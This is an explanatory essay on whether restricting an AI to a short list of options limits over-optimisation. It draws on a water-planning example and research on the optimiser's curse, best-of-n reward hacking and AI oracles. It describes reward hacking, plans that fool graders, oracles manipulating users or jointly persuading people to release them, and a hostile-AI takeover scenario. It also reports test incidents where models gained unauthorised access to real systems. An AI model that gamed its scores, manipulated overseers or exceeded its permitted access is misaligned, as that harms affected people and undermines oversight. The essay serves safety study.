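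The reply is weaker still when analysts count futures instead of probability functions, as they usually do. Exactly one future will happen, so counting every future equally is hard to distinguish from treating them all as equally likely. The Inland Empire agency's chosen plan succeeded in 175 of 200 simulated futures. If each future has the same probability, success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, the plan's expected value is also 175/200, or 0.875. Adding a hundred dry futures to the set would give drought more influence on which strategy wins, even though analysts may say that they make no claim about likelihood.

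### Why settle for good enough?

Robustness alone does not justify satisficing, because a planner who cares about robustness could still optimise. In 1966, for example, the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that has the highest expected value according to the largest share of probability functions.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better justification in voting theory. Starr's rule resembles plurality voting, in which each committee member votes for one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which members vote for every option they find satisfactory.

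Plurality voting can go wrong when similar options split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combination wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combination, with different subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly between them, each gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the combination should still win. Vote-splitting is a serious problem in planning because the boundaries between options are largely arbitrary. The water agency could list "raise the dam" once, or list five heights separately.

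Approval voting avoids the problem only if a new option cannot change what counts as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed threshold $t$. If $v(o)$ is the value of option $o$, and $\mu$ measures the size of a part of the committee, the planner chooses the option with the largest

$$\mu\left(\{\Pr \in R : \mathbb{E}_{\Pr}[v(o)] > t\}\right)$$

In words, this is the share of the committee that expects the option to do better than $t$.

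RDM analysts more often define "good enough" by regret, which changes with the list, as it did when the water agency added fallowing. With a fixed limit of $3.7 billion, recycling succeeds in all five futures whether or not fallowing is on the list. RDM's developers like regret because decision-makers do not want to look foolish in hindsight, but Mogensen and Thorstad give that reason less weight. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If nothing could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, every policy would have little or no regret, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe.

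Someone has to choose the fixed threshold, and a slightly lower one would remove recycling's lead. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that approval voting may be better than plurality voting but no better than some other methods, including ones that need no threshold.

### The standard and the options

Robust satisficing restricts the standard a planner uses to choose among its options, while an option list restricts the options themselves. Simon used separate symbols for the options a person considers and the simplified value of the results, and a planner can restrict either one alone. For example, Bendor reports that people in applied fields often search near the current solution, as Lindblom described, but then pick the best option they find. An AI that takes the highest-scoring strategy from a list also restricts the options but not the standard.

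An argument for robust satisficing therefore doesn't necessarily support using a list. Suppose an AI searches without a list for plans that keep shortage days below a fixed limit in every future. The plan that makes water so difficult to order that hardly anyone does will pass in both wet and dry years. Testing a plan in many futures guards against a wrong forecast, but this plan exploits a fault in the score, which is the same in every future.

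An open search might also find thousands of plans that pass in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners could choose between equally robust options on other grounds, for instance by ruling out any option that another dominates. This would only break an occasional tie among six strategies, but among thousands it could largely determine which plan is chosen. If the AI breaks ties by score, over-optimisation returns.

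A list also does not make the choice robust. If the AI picks the strategy with the lowest expected cost and relies on a forecast that gives drought a 5% chance, it may choose the dam, even though the dam is the worst of the agency's original four strategies if the climate turns out much drier.

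## How much does a short list limit over-optimisation?

A short list limits over-optimisation mainly because large errors in a score are rare, so a planner that considers few options encounters few of them. The list protects against some kinds of error better than others, and much of that protection can disappear if the AI chooses many times.

### Bits of selection

*Bits of selection* measure how much a choice can steer the outcome. Choosing among $k$ options carries $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice between two options carries one bit and a choice among four carries two. Choosing among the water agency's six strategies carries about 2.6 bits. A search through a billion plans carries about 30, and a search through all $10^{30}$ possible plans would carry about 100.

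Each extra bit doubles the maximum factor by which the AI can raise an outcome's probability above that of a random draw. With six strategies, it can raise the chance of desalination by a factor of six, from one in six to certainty, but it cannot bring about anything that none of the six would lead to. The number of bits does not measure the stakes, since deciding whether to start a war takes only one bit.

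When an AI chooses repeatedly, the bits from each choice add up, because the number of possible sequences multiplies. Suppose the agency lets the AI pick one of ten measures every year for twenty years. There are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, so choosing one takes about 66 bits, more than twice as many as choosing one of a billion plans. If one sequence in a billion exploits a serious fault in the score, a hundred billion sequences do.

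The AI can aim for a harmful combination of measures only if it picks each measure with the later ones in mind. If it scores each year's measures separately, it might still choose a harmful combination, but only by accident.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. This is the *optimiser's curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the result, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its estimate. If $c$ is the option with the highest estimate and $b$ is the one that is truly best, then

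$$\hat{v}_c - v_c \;\geq\; \hat{v}_b - v_b$$

because $\hat{v}_c$ is at least as large as $\hat{v}_b$, and $v_c$ is no larger than $v_b$. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the planner's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

The disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, since the planner is then choosing only on error. If the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), the disappointment is the average of the highest of $n$ draws, which grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The last column below shows a milder case, in which some options are better than others.

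| Options | Bits | Highest of $n$ standard normal draws | True value of the top-scoring option, if value and error vary equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 | 3.44 |

In the milder case, true value and error are independent standard normal draws, and the score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of ten scores averages $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.18$. Value and error contribute equally to the variation, so on average the chosen option is worth half of that, 1.09, and its score is too high by the same amount.

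With this kind of error, an agency that considers a million plans instead of ten ends up with a plan that falls further short of its score but is still better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors, which is that the real share of a high score equals the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, only a tenth of the score is real. The best-looking of ten options is then still better than a random pick, by an average of 0.49 standard deviations of the true values.

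Errors that affect all the options equally do not matter, because they leave the ranking unchanged. For example, if the agency's simulator underestimates the price of concrete, the dam and the desalination plant may both look too cheap. Clear differences between options also help, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2006, they gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced that figure to an error in their simulation and raised it to 0.54.

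Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement of what such options are usually worth. In the milder case, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but keeps the ranking the same. The ranking changes only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box was labelled 50, which was accurate to within a coin. The other nine labels could be wrong by up to about 20, and the highest was 60. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so the best choice was the accurately labelled box. Other commenters asked where the prior should come from. A wrong prior can do only limited damage when there are six options, but an open search may find the plans for which the prior is most wrong.

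### Heavy tails

Over-optimisation does less harm when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors almost never occur. A distribution has *heavy tails* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Wealth, for example, has a heavier tail than height. If two people's combined wealth is extraordinary, one of them is probably a billionaire, whereas if their combined height is extraordinary, both are probably tall.

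*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether harder selection does any good can depend on how heavy the tails of the errors are. In one version of the argument, a planner picks a random option from those that score above a threshold, and the threshold is then raised. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of the true values, the expected true value keeps rising too, without limit if true values are unbounded. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values do not, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average for all options. In that case, an option with an enormous score almost certainly has an enormous error, so its score is almost no guide to its true value.

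Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the problem, since the planner does no worse than someone choosing at random. For the water agency, that means choosing at random from six strategies that its engineers consider sensible.

Selection can do worse than chance only if the error in a plan's score is linked to the plan's true value. The plan that makes water very hard to order is an example, because the difficulty that earns it an excellent score also ruins farms. In cases like this, some of the worst plans get the highest scores.

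When the score's error depends on an option's true value, picking the highest score can also lead to a poor choice when the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exactly right for very good and very bad options, but for options in the middle it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The score is right on average at every level of quality, but the very highest scores go to mediocre options.

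The evidence on real scoring systems is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are AI models trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in the most realistic test, which used 16,000 chatbot answers. But Gao and colleagues found that hard selection made answers worse, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are linked in practice.

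### One bad plan in ten thousand

A simple case shows how a link between high scores and harm can make selection help at first and hurt later. Suppose one plan in 10,000 scores superbly and is disastrous, with a true value of −100, and that the AI always picks such a plan if it sees one. All other plans behave as in the milder case above. If the AI considers $k$ random plans, the chance that at least one is disastrous is

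$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^k$$

| Random plans considered | Chance that one is disastrous | Average true value of the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | −100 |

The best number of plans for the AI to consider here is about 30. Comparing ordinary plans brings most of its benefit early on, while the risk of disaster keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of plans.

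That number depends on how bad the disaster is. If its true value were −10,000 instead of −100, even ten plans would be too many, because a 0.1% chance of disaster would lower the average true value by 10, while selection would raise it by only about 1. A short list therefore gives little protection against an extreme outcome unless its plans are safer than average.

### A limit that needs no trust in the AI

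A simple bound holds for any list, whatever the score and however the AI uses it. Let $h_i$ be the harm from option $i$, let $\bar{h}$ be the average harm across the list, and assume that no harm is negative. The harm from the chosen option $c$ is one of the terms in the total, so it cannot exceed the total:

$$h_c \;\leq\; h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_k \;=\; k\,\bar{h}$$

The AI's choice is therefore at most $k$ times as harmful as a random draw from the list. It is exactly $k$ times as harmful when the AI picks the only harmful option.

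Harm can be measured by regret, because regret is never negative. In the future with costly energy, the four original strategies in the water agency's table have regrets of 0, 2.5, 0.8 and 0.1 billion dollars. The average is 0.85 billion dollars. The bound is four times the average, or 3.4 billion, and the actual worst case is 2.5 billion.

The bound holds however intelligent the AI is and whatever its aims are. It assumes that the AI affects the world only through its choice, and that each option's harm is the same whoever picks it. Harms must also be non-negative, because otherwise a large benefit from one option could cancel out a large harm from another in the average. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, rely on a similar bound.

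The proof doesn't guarantee a low average, so people have to keep it down by writing good options. If one of six strategies would do $60 billion of damage and the other five would do none, the average is $10 billion and the bound is $60 billion.

For repeated choices, the bound depends on whether the harms interact. For example, a planner might choose from a list of ten options every year for twenty years. If each choice does its own separate harm, the total harm is still at most ten times what random choices would do on average. If the harm comes from combinations of choices, the bound applies to whole sequences. There are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, so the factor is $10^{20}$ instead of ten.

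The same reasoning limits the optimiser's curse. Applied to squared errors, it shows that if errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of $k$ options cannot be overestimated by more than $\sqrt{k}$ on average, however heavy the tails are. This limit is 2.45 for six options and 1,000 for a million. If the errors are normal, the limits fall to 1.27 and 4.86. With a short list, people therefore need to know very little about the tails.

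Losses can grow with the square root of the number of options. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in one case, choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ answers loses at least about $0.17\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's typical error.

### Experiments on picking the best of many

Researchers have tested these ideas with *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model produces $n$ answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. This resembles choosing from an option list, except that a model writes the options.

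Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n, which generates n answers and picks the one a reward model scores highest. They used a small reward model to pick the answers and a large one, in place of human judges, to measure how good they were. As n grew, the score from the large model rose at first and then fell, as it did with training. Increasing the small model's size or training data reduced the decline.

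Gao and colleagues measured selection by how far the chosen answers had moved, statistically, from the model's usual answers. For best-of-n this distance, the KL divergence, is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers comes to about 10 units, or 14.4 bits, which is slightly below the 15.9 bits from counting options. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in true score closely followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. It implies that once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, selection has undone all of its own gains.

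The decline can begin much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels used for training were wrong, about as much disagreement as real human labels contain. Best-of-n made answers worse once $n$ went above 16. Choosing one option from sixteen is only four bits of selection, and many people would call sixteen options a short list.

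*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains when the decline happens. It describes four possible patterns as $n$ grows, in which true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper's claim that true quality can change direction at most once is too strong. If true quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, it can change direction twice as $n$ grows. The paper's experiments, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, included several cases where true quality rose and then collapsed.

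Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up once there are roughly $n^\star$ answers, where

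$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common.

The formula is extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point is about 7 answers. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the turning point rises to about 3,000.

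Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate such a turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The best-of-n research partly contradicts them. Khalaf and colleagues can find the turning point if they have true scores for a sample of answers, and Yano and colleagues estimate it from the pattern of scores alone. Neither method would help a water agency much with a single thirty-year decision, because the agency has no sample of finished thirty-year plans. It would have to set a low limit without knowing where the turning point is.

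Selection can also go wrong when the options are physical actions. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a simulated robot arm choose among up to 75 candidate movements, using a checker with deliberate errors. In one test, the checker misjudged where objects were, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. The robot rejected every movement the checker predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe movements it chose still rose from 95 to 161 as the candidates increased from 5 to 75. A safety filter cannot prevent this if it relies on the same faulty predictions.

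Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% even with the faulty checkers, and to 49.8% with a perfect one. The rate fell in some groups of tasks. In one that involved human safety, it dropped from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups because they showed the problem clearly, so they are not typical.

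The robot example also shows why counting bits can overstate an AI's influence. The robot chose up to 40 times per task, so even with five candidates at a time, there were $5^{40}$ possible sequences, or about 93 bits. But it looked only a moment ahead when making each choice, so it could not use those bits to carry out a long plan.

Some remedies keep the long list but change how an option is chosen from it. Khalaf and colleagues pick at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, so that one inflated score does not determine the choice. A similar rule helped the robot modestly, for instance raising safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% with one of the faulty checkers. Developers can also combine several reward models, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), this reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it.

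### Where the options come from

Some AI safety researchers argue that choosing among a few plans is fundamentally different from searching for whatever a grader rates highest. When the water agency's engineers write six strategies, they are thinking about how to supply water, and the score only helps to choose among the six. In an open search, the score also determines which plans the AI comes up with. The AI looks for anything that scores highly, including plans that fool the grader, and a more capable AI is better at finding those plans. The researchers expect this problem even with simple goals such as producing diamonds, because it comes from how the AI searches.

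A good grader could plausibly keep up with a clever planner that aims to solve the problem, since judging a plan is arguably easier than inventing one. This is less plausible if the planner uses information about how the grader works to design plans that exploit its weaknesses.

Another reply is that the difference is only one of degree. Best-of-n is the same procedure with 6 answers as with 60,000, and its results get worse gradually as the number grows. The researchers who make the original argument accept that the optimiser's curse comes in degrees, but they think it will rarely cause a serious mistake when a person compares a few ordinary plans.

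Gao and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence for this second reply. Besides best-of-n, they tested reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce high-scoring answers instead of sampling its usual ones. The two methods looked similar when compared at the same score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality. It should have done much worse than best-of-n if aiming at the score were a different kind of danger. But those models dated from 2022 and were probably far too weak to work out how to fool the grader, so the result may not hold for a planner that can.

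The calculations above treat plans as random draws, so they usually underestimate how much an open search over-optimises. AlphaEvolve, for example, builds each generation of programs from the best of the previous one, so it can find a rare exploit in far fewer attempts than random sampling would take.

Human-written options are probably much safer than randomly drawn ones. Most plans that score very well but end in disaster are strange, and an engineer would have no reason to propose them. If that makes such plans a hundred times rarer among human-written options, the chance that a list of ten contains one falls from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000.

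However, people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. If all the engineers wrongly believe that the underground basin refills quickly, several of their strategies may depend on that assumption, and cutting the list from ten options to six would do little to reduce the risk.

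## How can a list of harmless-looking options still lead to harm?

The water agency's list can lead to harm even if its engineers share no false belief and every option would be harmless if it went as they imagine. Two harmless options can be dangerous together, choosing an option can change the conditions that made it look good, and a short description of an option leaves most of the decisions to whoever carries it out.

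### Answers that combine

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world through what people do with its answers, and Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a motive for manipulating their users. One of their remedies is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only pick from a list $L$ of permitted answers and so cannot compose a persuasive argument. No answer on the list would do harm if the oracle gave it.

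The oracle also needs an *episodic reward*, meaning that people settle its reward for one question before they ask the next. Armstrong describes this in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles. The oracle runs for a single episode and receives its reward by the end, so it has no incentive to influence anything later.

An oracle that adds up its rewards across questions might choose an answer for its effect on the next question. Suppose it expects a reward of 8 for recommending recycling and 7 for recommending underground storage. If the agency adopts storage, its next question will be about groundwater, which the oracle predicts well, so the next reward will be 9 instead of 6. The oracle therefore recommends storage, for a total of 16 instead of 14. With an episodic reward, which counts only the current answer, it would recommend recycling.

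Episodic reward is hard to apply to long plans. Nobody can wait thirty years to reward an AI for a water strategy, so people have to estimate at the end of the episode how the strategy will turn out. The AI then has a reason to pick whichever option will look good at that point.

People may also act on several answers at once. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that even if a list $L$ is safe, $L \times L$, the set of all pairs of answers, may not be. For example, the agency's list of summer maintenance jobs might include emptying the main reservoir to repair the dam and closing the pipeline that brings in imported water. Either job is routine, but doing both in the same month would leave the region with almost no water. A list of ten jobs has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to check, and a group of three can be dangerous even if every pair within it is safe.

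Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result for AI agents. Suppose one agent has capability $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and a forbidden outcome $f$ requires both. Each agent passes a separate safety check because it cannot reach $f$ alone, but together they can. The example is deliberately minimal, and Spera acknowledges that security engineers have studied the same problem for decades. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion about agents that write and run their own programs.

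Spera also checked how often real tasks have this structure in 900 records of AI systems working with several software tools. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed two or more things to be in place together. Those steps were mostly ordinary parts of a task, so the figure is evidence that joint requirements are common but is little evidence of how often they are dangerous.

Splitting a question can create the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. People could divide it between two oracles that each give 5 bits by choosing from 32 answers, since $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$. This is safe if people can verify the first answer before they ask for the second. If they can verify only the complete answer, each oracle's reward depends on both parts. Each oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message, and in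 Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, reading that message leads people to release both oracles. The oracles may not need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do.

Ten bits is very little for a manipulative message, so two short answers are unlikely to persuade anyone to do something drastic. The danger is greater when people split a question into many parts, or when they haven't looked at every combination of answers.

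Suppose the agency wants a site for new wells and has a map of 1,024 plots in 32 rows and 32 columns. One oracle picks the row and the other picks the column. No row or column is dangerous in itself, but one plot lies over an old landfill, where pumping would draw chemicals into the aquifer. That plot would also yield the most water in its first year. If the agency rewards both oracles for first-year yield, they get the highest reward by picking that plot's row and column.

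The agency could instead group the plots into 32 districts and ask one oracle which district is most promising. It would drill test wells there, reward the oracle for the result, and only then ask which of the district's 32 plots to use. Engineers could strike out the landfill before the second question, and they would inspect only 32 plots instead of 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend low-bandwidth oracles mainly for questions like this, which people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

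### Answers that make themselves true

An answer can also cause harm by changing the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes this risk for an oracle designed to give the answer that is most likely to come true. If the oracle has a lot of freedom in phrasing the answer, it may choose wording that makes the answer come true. A list removes that freedom, but the oracle's choice of entry can still make the answer come true.

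Suppose an oracle recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its reward is the amount that stock rises over the year. If nobody acted on the recommendation, stock A would rise by 10% and stock B by 7%. But investors buy whichever stock the oracle recommends. Their buying would add only 2 percentage points to A's rise, because A is a large company, but 8 to B's, because B is small. The oracle recommends B, which rises by 15%. The recommendation was correct, but more than half of the rise came from the recommendation itself, and people who bought late may lose money when the effect fades.

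Armstrong and O'Rorke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would be best without the oracle's influence is still the best once that influence counts. One way to write this is to let $u(a)$ be the reward that answer $a$ would earn if nobody acted on it, and $e(a)$ the amount that giving the answer adds. If $a^*$ has the highest $u$, the question is top answer preserving when every other answer $b$ satisfies

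$$e(b) - e(a^*) \;<\; u(a^*) - u(b)$$

In words, no rival may gain more from the oracle's influence than it lacks in merit. For the two stocks, the left side is 6 points and the right side is 3, so the condition fails. If the recommendation added only 4 points to B, A would still lead, 12% to 11%.

The condition holds easily when one answer is far better than the rest, or when people's reactions cannot affect the result, as with a forecast of next winter's rainfall. It is much harder to meet when a prediction can make itself true. An oracle asked which bank is most likely to fail could name any of several banks, start a run on it, and be right.

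Water strategies fall in between. The agency's cost table treats population growth as outside the agency's control, but a strategy may affect growth. Suppose the region would grow fast if the agency announced nothing. The dam is then the cheapest of the four original strategies, at $3.2 billion, and cutting demand is the most expensive, at $4.5 billion. But cutting demand involves high water prices, which may discourage builders. If growth slows as a result, the strategy costs only $1.4 billion. An AI that predicts this and ranks strategies by cost will choose to cut demand. The region will then have fewer new homes, a loss that the score does not count.

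The AI has not made an error here, since people generally want it to consider a strategy's effects. But the engineers who put "cut demand" on the list were thinking about leaks and lawn watering, and may not have noticed that it would also affect housing. When a question is not top answer preserving, people should find out how the choice itself changes the result and decide whether they want that effect.

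Some answers make themselves false, which can be just as harmful. Suppose the agency asks which of its pipelines will burst this winter and rewards the oracle if the one it names bursts. One pipeline has a 60% chance of bursting, but the agency could repair it within a week. Another has a 30% chance, and nobody can repair it before spring. If the oracle names the first, the agency will fix it and the oracle will probably earn nothing. So the oracle names the second, and the agency loses the more useful warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks usually hope to prove the prediction wrong.

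A list does limit these effects. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong argues that an AI that only makes predictions could still lead people to do things they would never otherwise have thought of, if it found a strange prediction that would come true once they heard it. An AI that chooses among six ordinary strategies cannot offer a strange one, so at most it can favour whichever of the six gains most from being chosen.

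### Judging a choice that affects the result

Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest judging the oracle's choice by comparison. *Contest* gives the example of a funder with a million possible AI safety projects. The oracle names a team to fund, and the funder also picks a team at random. Both teams receive money for a year, and the oracle earns its reward if people then judge that its team did better.

Money helps almost any team, but the oracle gains nothing from this because both teams receive funding. The funder can also compare the two teams' results, which is useful because it is hard to judge one research project in isolation. The comparison would be fairer if the judges did not know which team the oracle chose, since the oracle's reputation could influence their verdict.

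This reward makes the oracle favour reliable projects over risky ones with larger payoffs. Suppose one project reliably does better than 80% of the others, while a second has a 40% chance of beating all of them and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. The first wins the comparison about 80% of the time and the second about 40%, so the oracle names the first, even if the second would be worth a hundred times as much if it succeeded. The scheme also costs twice as much as funding one project, and it requires a list from which even a random pick is acceptable.

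A water agency could use the scheme for small measures, such as trying one leak-repair programme in one district and a randomly chosen programme in a similar district, but it could not build both a desalination plant and a randomly chosen alternative for the same region just to compare them.

Another remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, a separate mechanism occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it, and people reward the oracle only on those occasions. The oracle therefore gains nothing from influencing its readers. When the agency asks about the pipelines, the oracle names the one with a 60% chance of bursting. The drawback is that the agency gets no warning in the winters when the mechanism erases the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures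 happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so people always see the answer.

Counterfactual oracles are less convenient for choosing a strategy, because the agency wants to know what will happen if it *does* follow the advice. For the research projects, Armstrong proposes that the agency commit in advance to funding two random teams whenever the mechanism erases the answer. The agency can then ask which team would most consistently outperform the others in that situation.

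Both kinds of oracle depend on who will control the reward. A commenter on *Contest* imagined that a hostile AI was about to appear and, if it took over, would give the oracle the maximum reward. If one of the listed options would stop that AI, a low-bandwidth oracle would have a reason to recommend a different one. The commenter considered this milder than the same problem in oracles that can give long answers, where the hostile AI might shape the whole message. Settling the reward quickly reduces the risk because it leaves less time for something else to take control of it.

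### Decisions that the option leaves open

The option "Build a desalination plant" leaves thousands of decisions open, including the site, the design of the seawater intake, the electricity supplier, the contractors and how to dispose of the brine (the very salty water left over). The engineers who wrote the option probably pictured a plant much like others they had seen, but a plant that discharged its brine into a shallow bay and killed most of the life there would also fit the description.

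Lawyers and economists have long studied this kind of gap in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an ideal, the *complete contingent contract*, which would specify an agent's reward for every action in every situation. People can almost never write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because the parties probably do not intend to require delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

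Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for these gaps, and most of them apply to the desalination plant. The agency's engineers cannot foresee every problem, and writing instructions for all the ones they can foresee would take years. Some requirements, such as taking reasonable care of marine life, are hard to state precisely or to verify. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. The agency might sensibly wait to choose an electricity supplier until it knows what power will cost.

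They conclude that errors in reward functions, the formulas that specify what an AI should achieve, are routine and largely unavoidable. With an option list, the AI doesn't need a perfect reward function to choose an option, but if it also carries the option out, it needs some standard for the thousands of smaller decisions involved. If that standard is the original score, the AI can search freely among all the ways to build the plant, and over-optimisation returns within a single option.

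Human contractors can exploit gaps in their contracts too, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and culture fill many of them with implied terms. A construction firm knows it may not bribe an inspector or dump waste in a neighbour's field, even if its contract doesn't say so. They propose research on AI that can fill gaps in a similar way.

Today's language models know much about law and custom, but they do not always apply that knowledge while working on a task. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which models caused harm through the means they used to carry out tasks set by people. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had intended to isolate from the internet. Their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access and did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.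 While trying to complete the tests, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task. It attributed the harm partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the systems were real or outside the exercise. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it judged the behaviour misaligned.

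One model could recognize the relevant rule when asked but failed to apply it. When researchers asked who had given it permission to enter a real company's system, it answered every time that no one had. But when they re-ran key moments of the incident without asking, its reasoning questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs.

Written limits helped, but their effect faded. When researchers reminded another of the models to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A restriction at the top of a thirty-year plan could lose its effect in the same way unless something repeats or enforces it.

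These were tests of hacking ability, run without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model originally involved. None of the incidents involved an option list, but they show that an AI can stick to a task people chose and still take steps that nobody approved.

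### Why finer lists grow so quickly

The agency can narrow the gap by writing more specific options. "Build a desalination plant at the old power station, with a buried intake and a brine pipe two miles long" leaves much less room for an unpleasant surprise. But if the agency wants the AI to choose among the specific versions, the list soon becomes too long to read. With only 20 open decisions and four possibilities for each, the number of versions is

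$$4^{20} \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion}$$

Someone reading one version every minute without a break would need about two million years to read them all. The list would also lose most of its value as a limit on over-optimisation.

The agency could keep the list short by writing a single detailed version of each strategy. Each entry would then be long, because a complete plan also has to cover surprises. If ten things might go wrong during construction, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, and some will need their own instructions. General rules such as "if costs rise, delay the second phase" make the plan shorter, but someone then has to interpret them. The single version may also be a poor one, since the engineers have to settle every detail before they know what construction will be like.

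A middle course is to present the choices in stages. The AI first picks a strategy, then a site from a list of four, then an intake from another list of four, and so on. For 20 decisions, people write only 80 entries. But those entries can still combine into a trillion different plants, and a harmless site and a harmless brine pipe may be harmful together. People therefore have to write or check each new list with the earlier choices in mind, and remove any option that would cause harm in combination with them.

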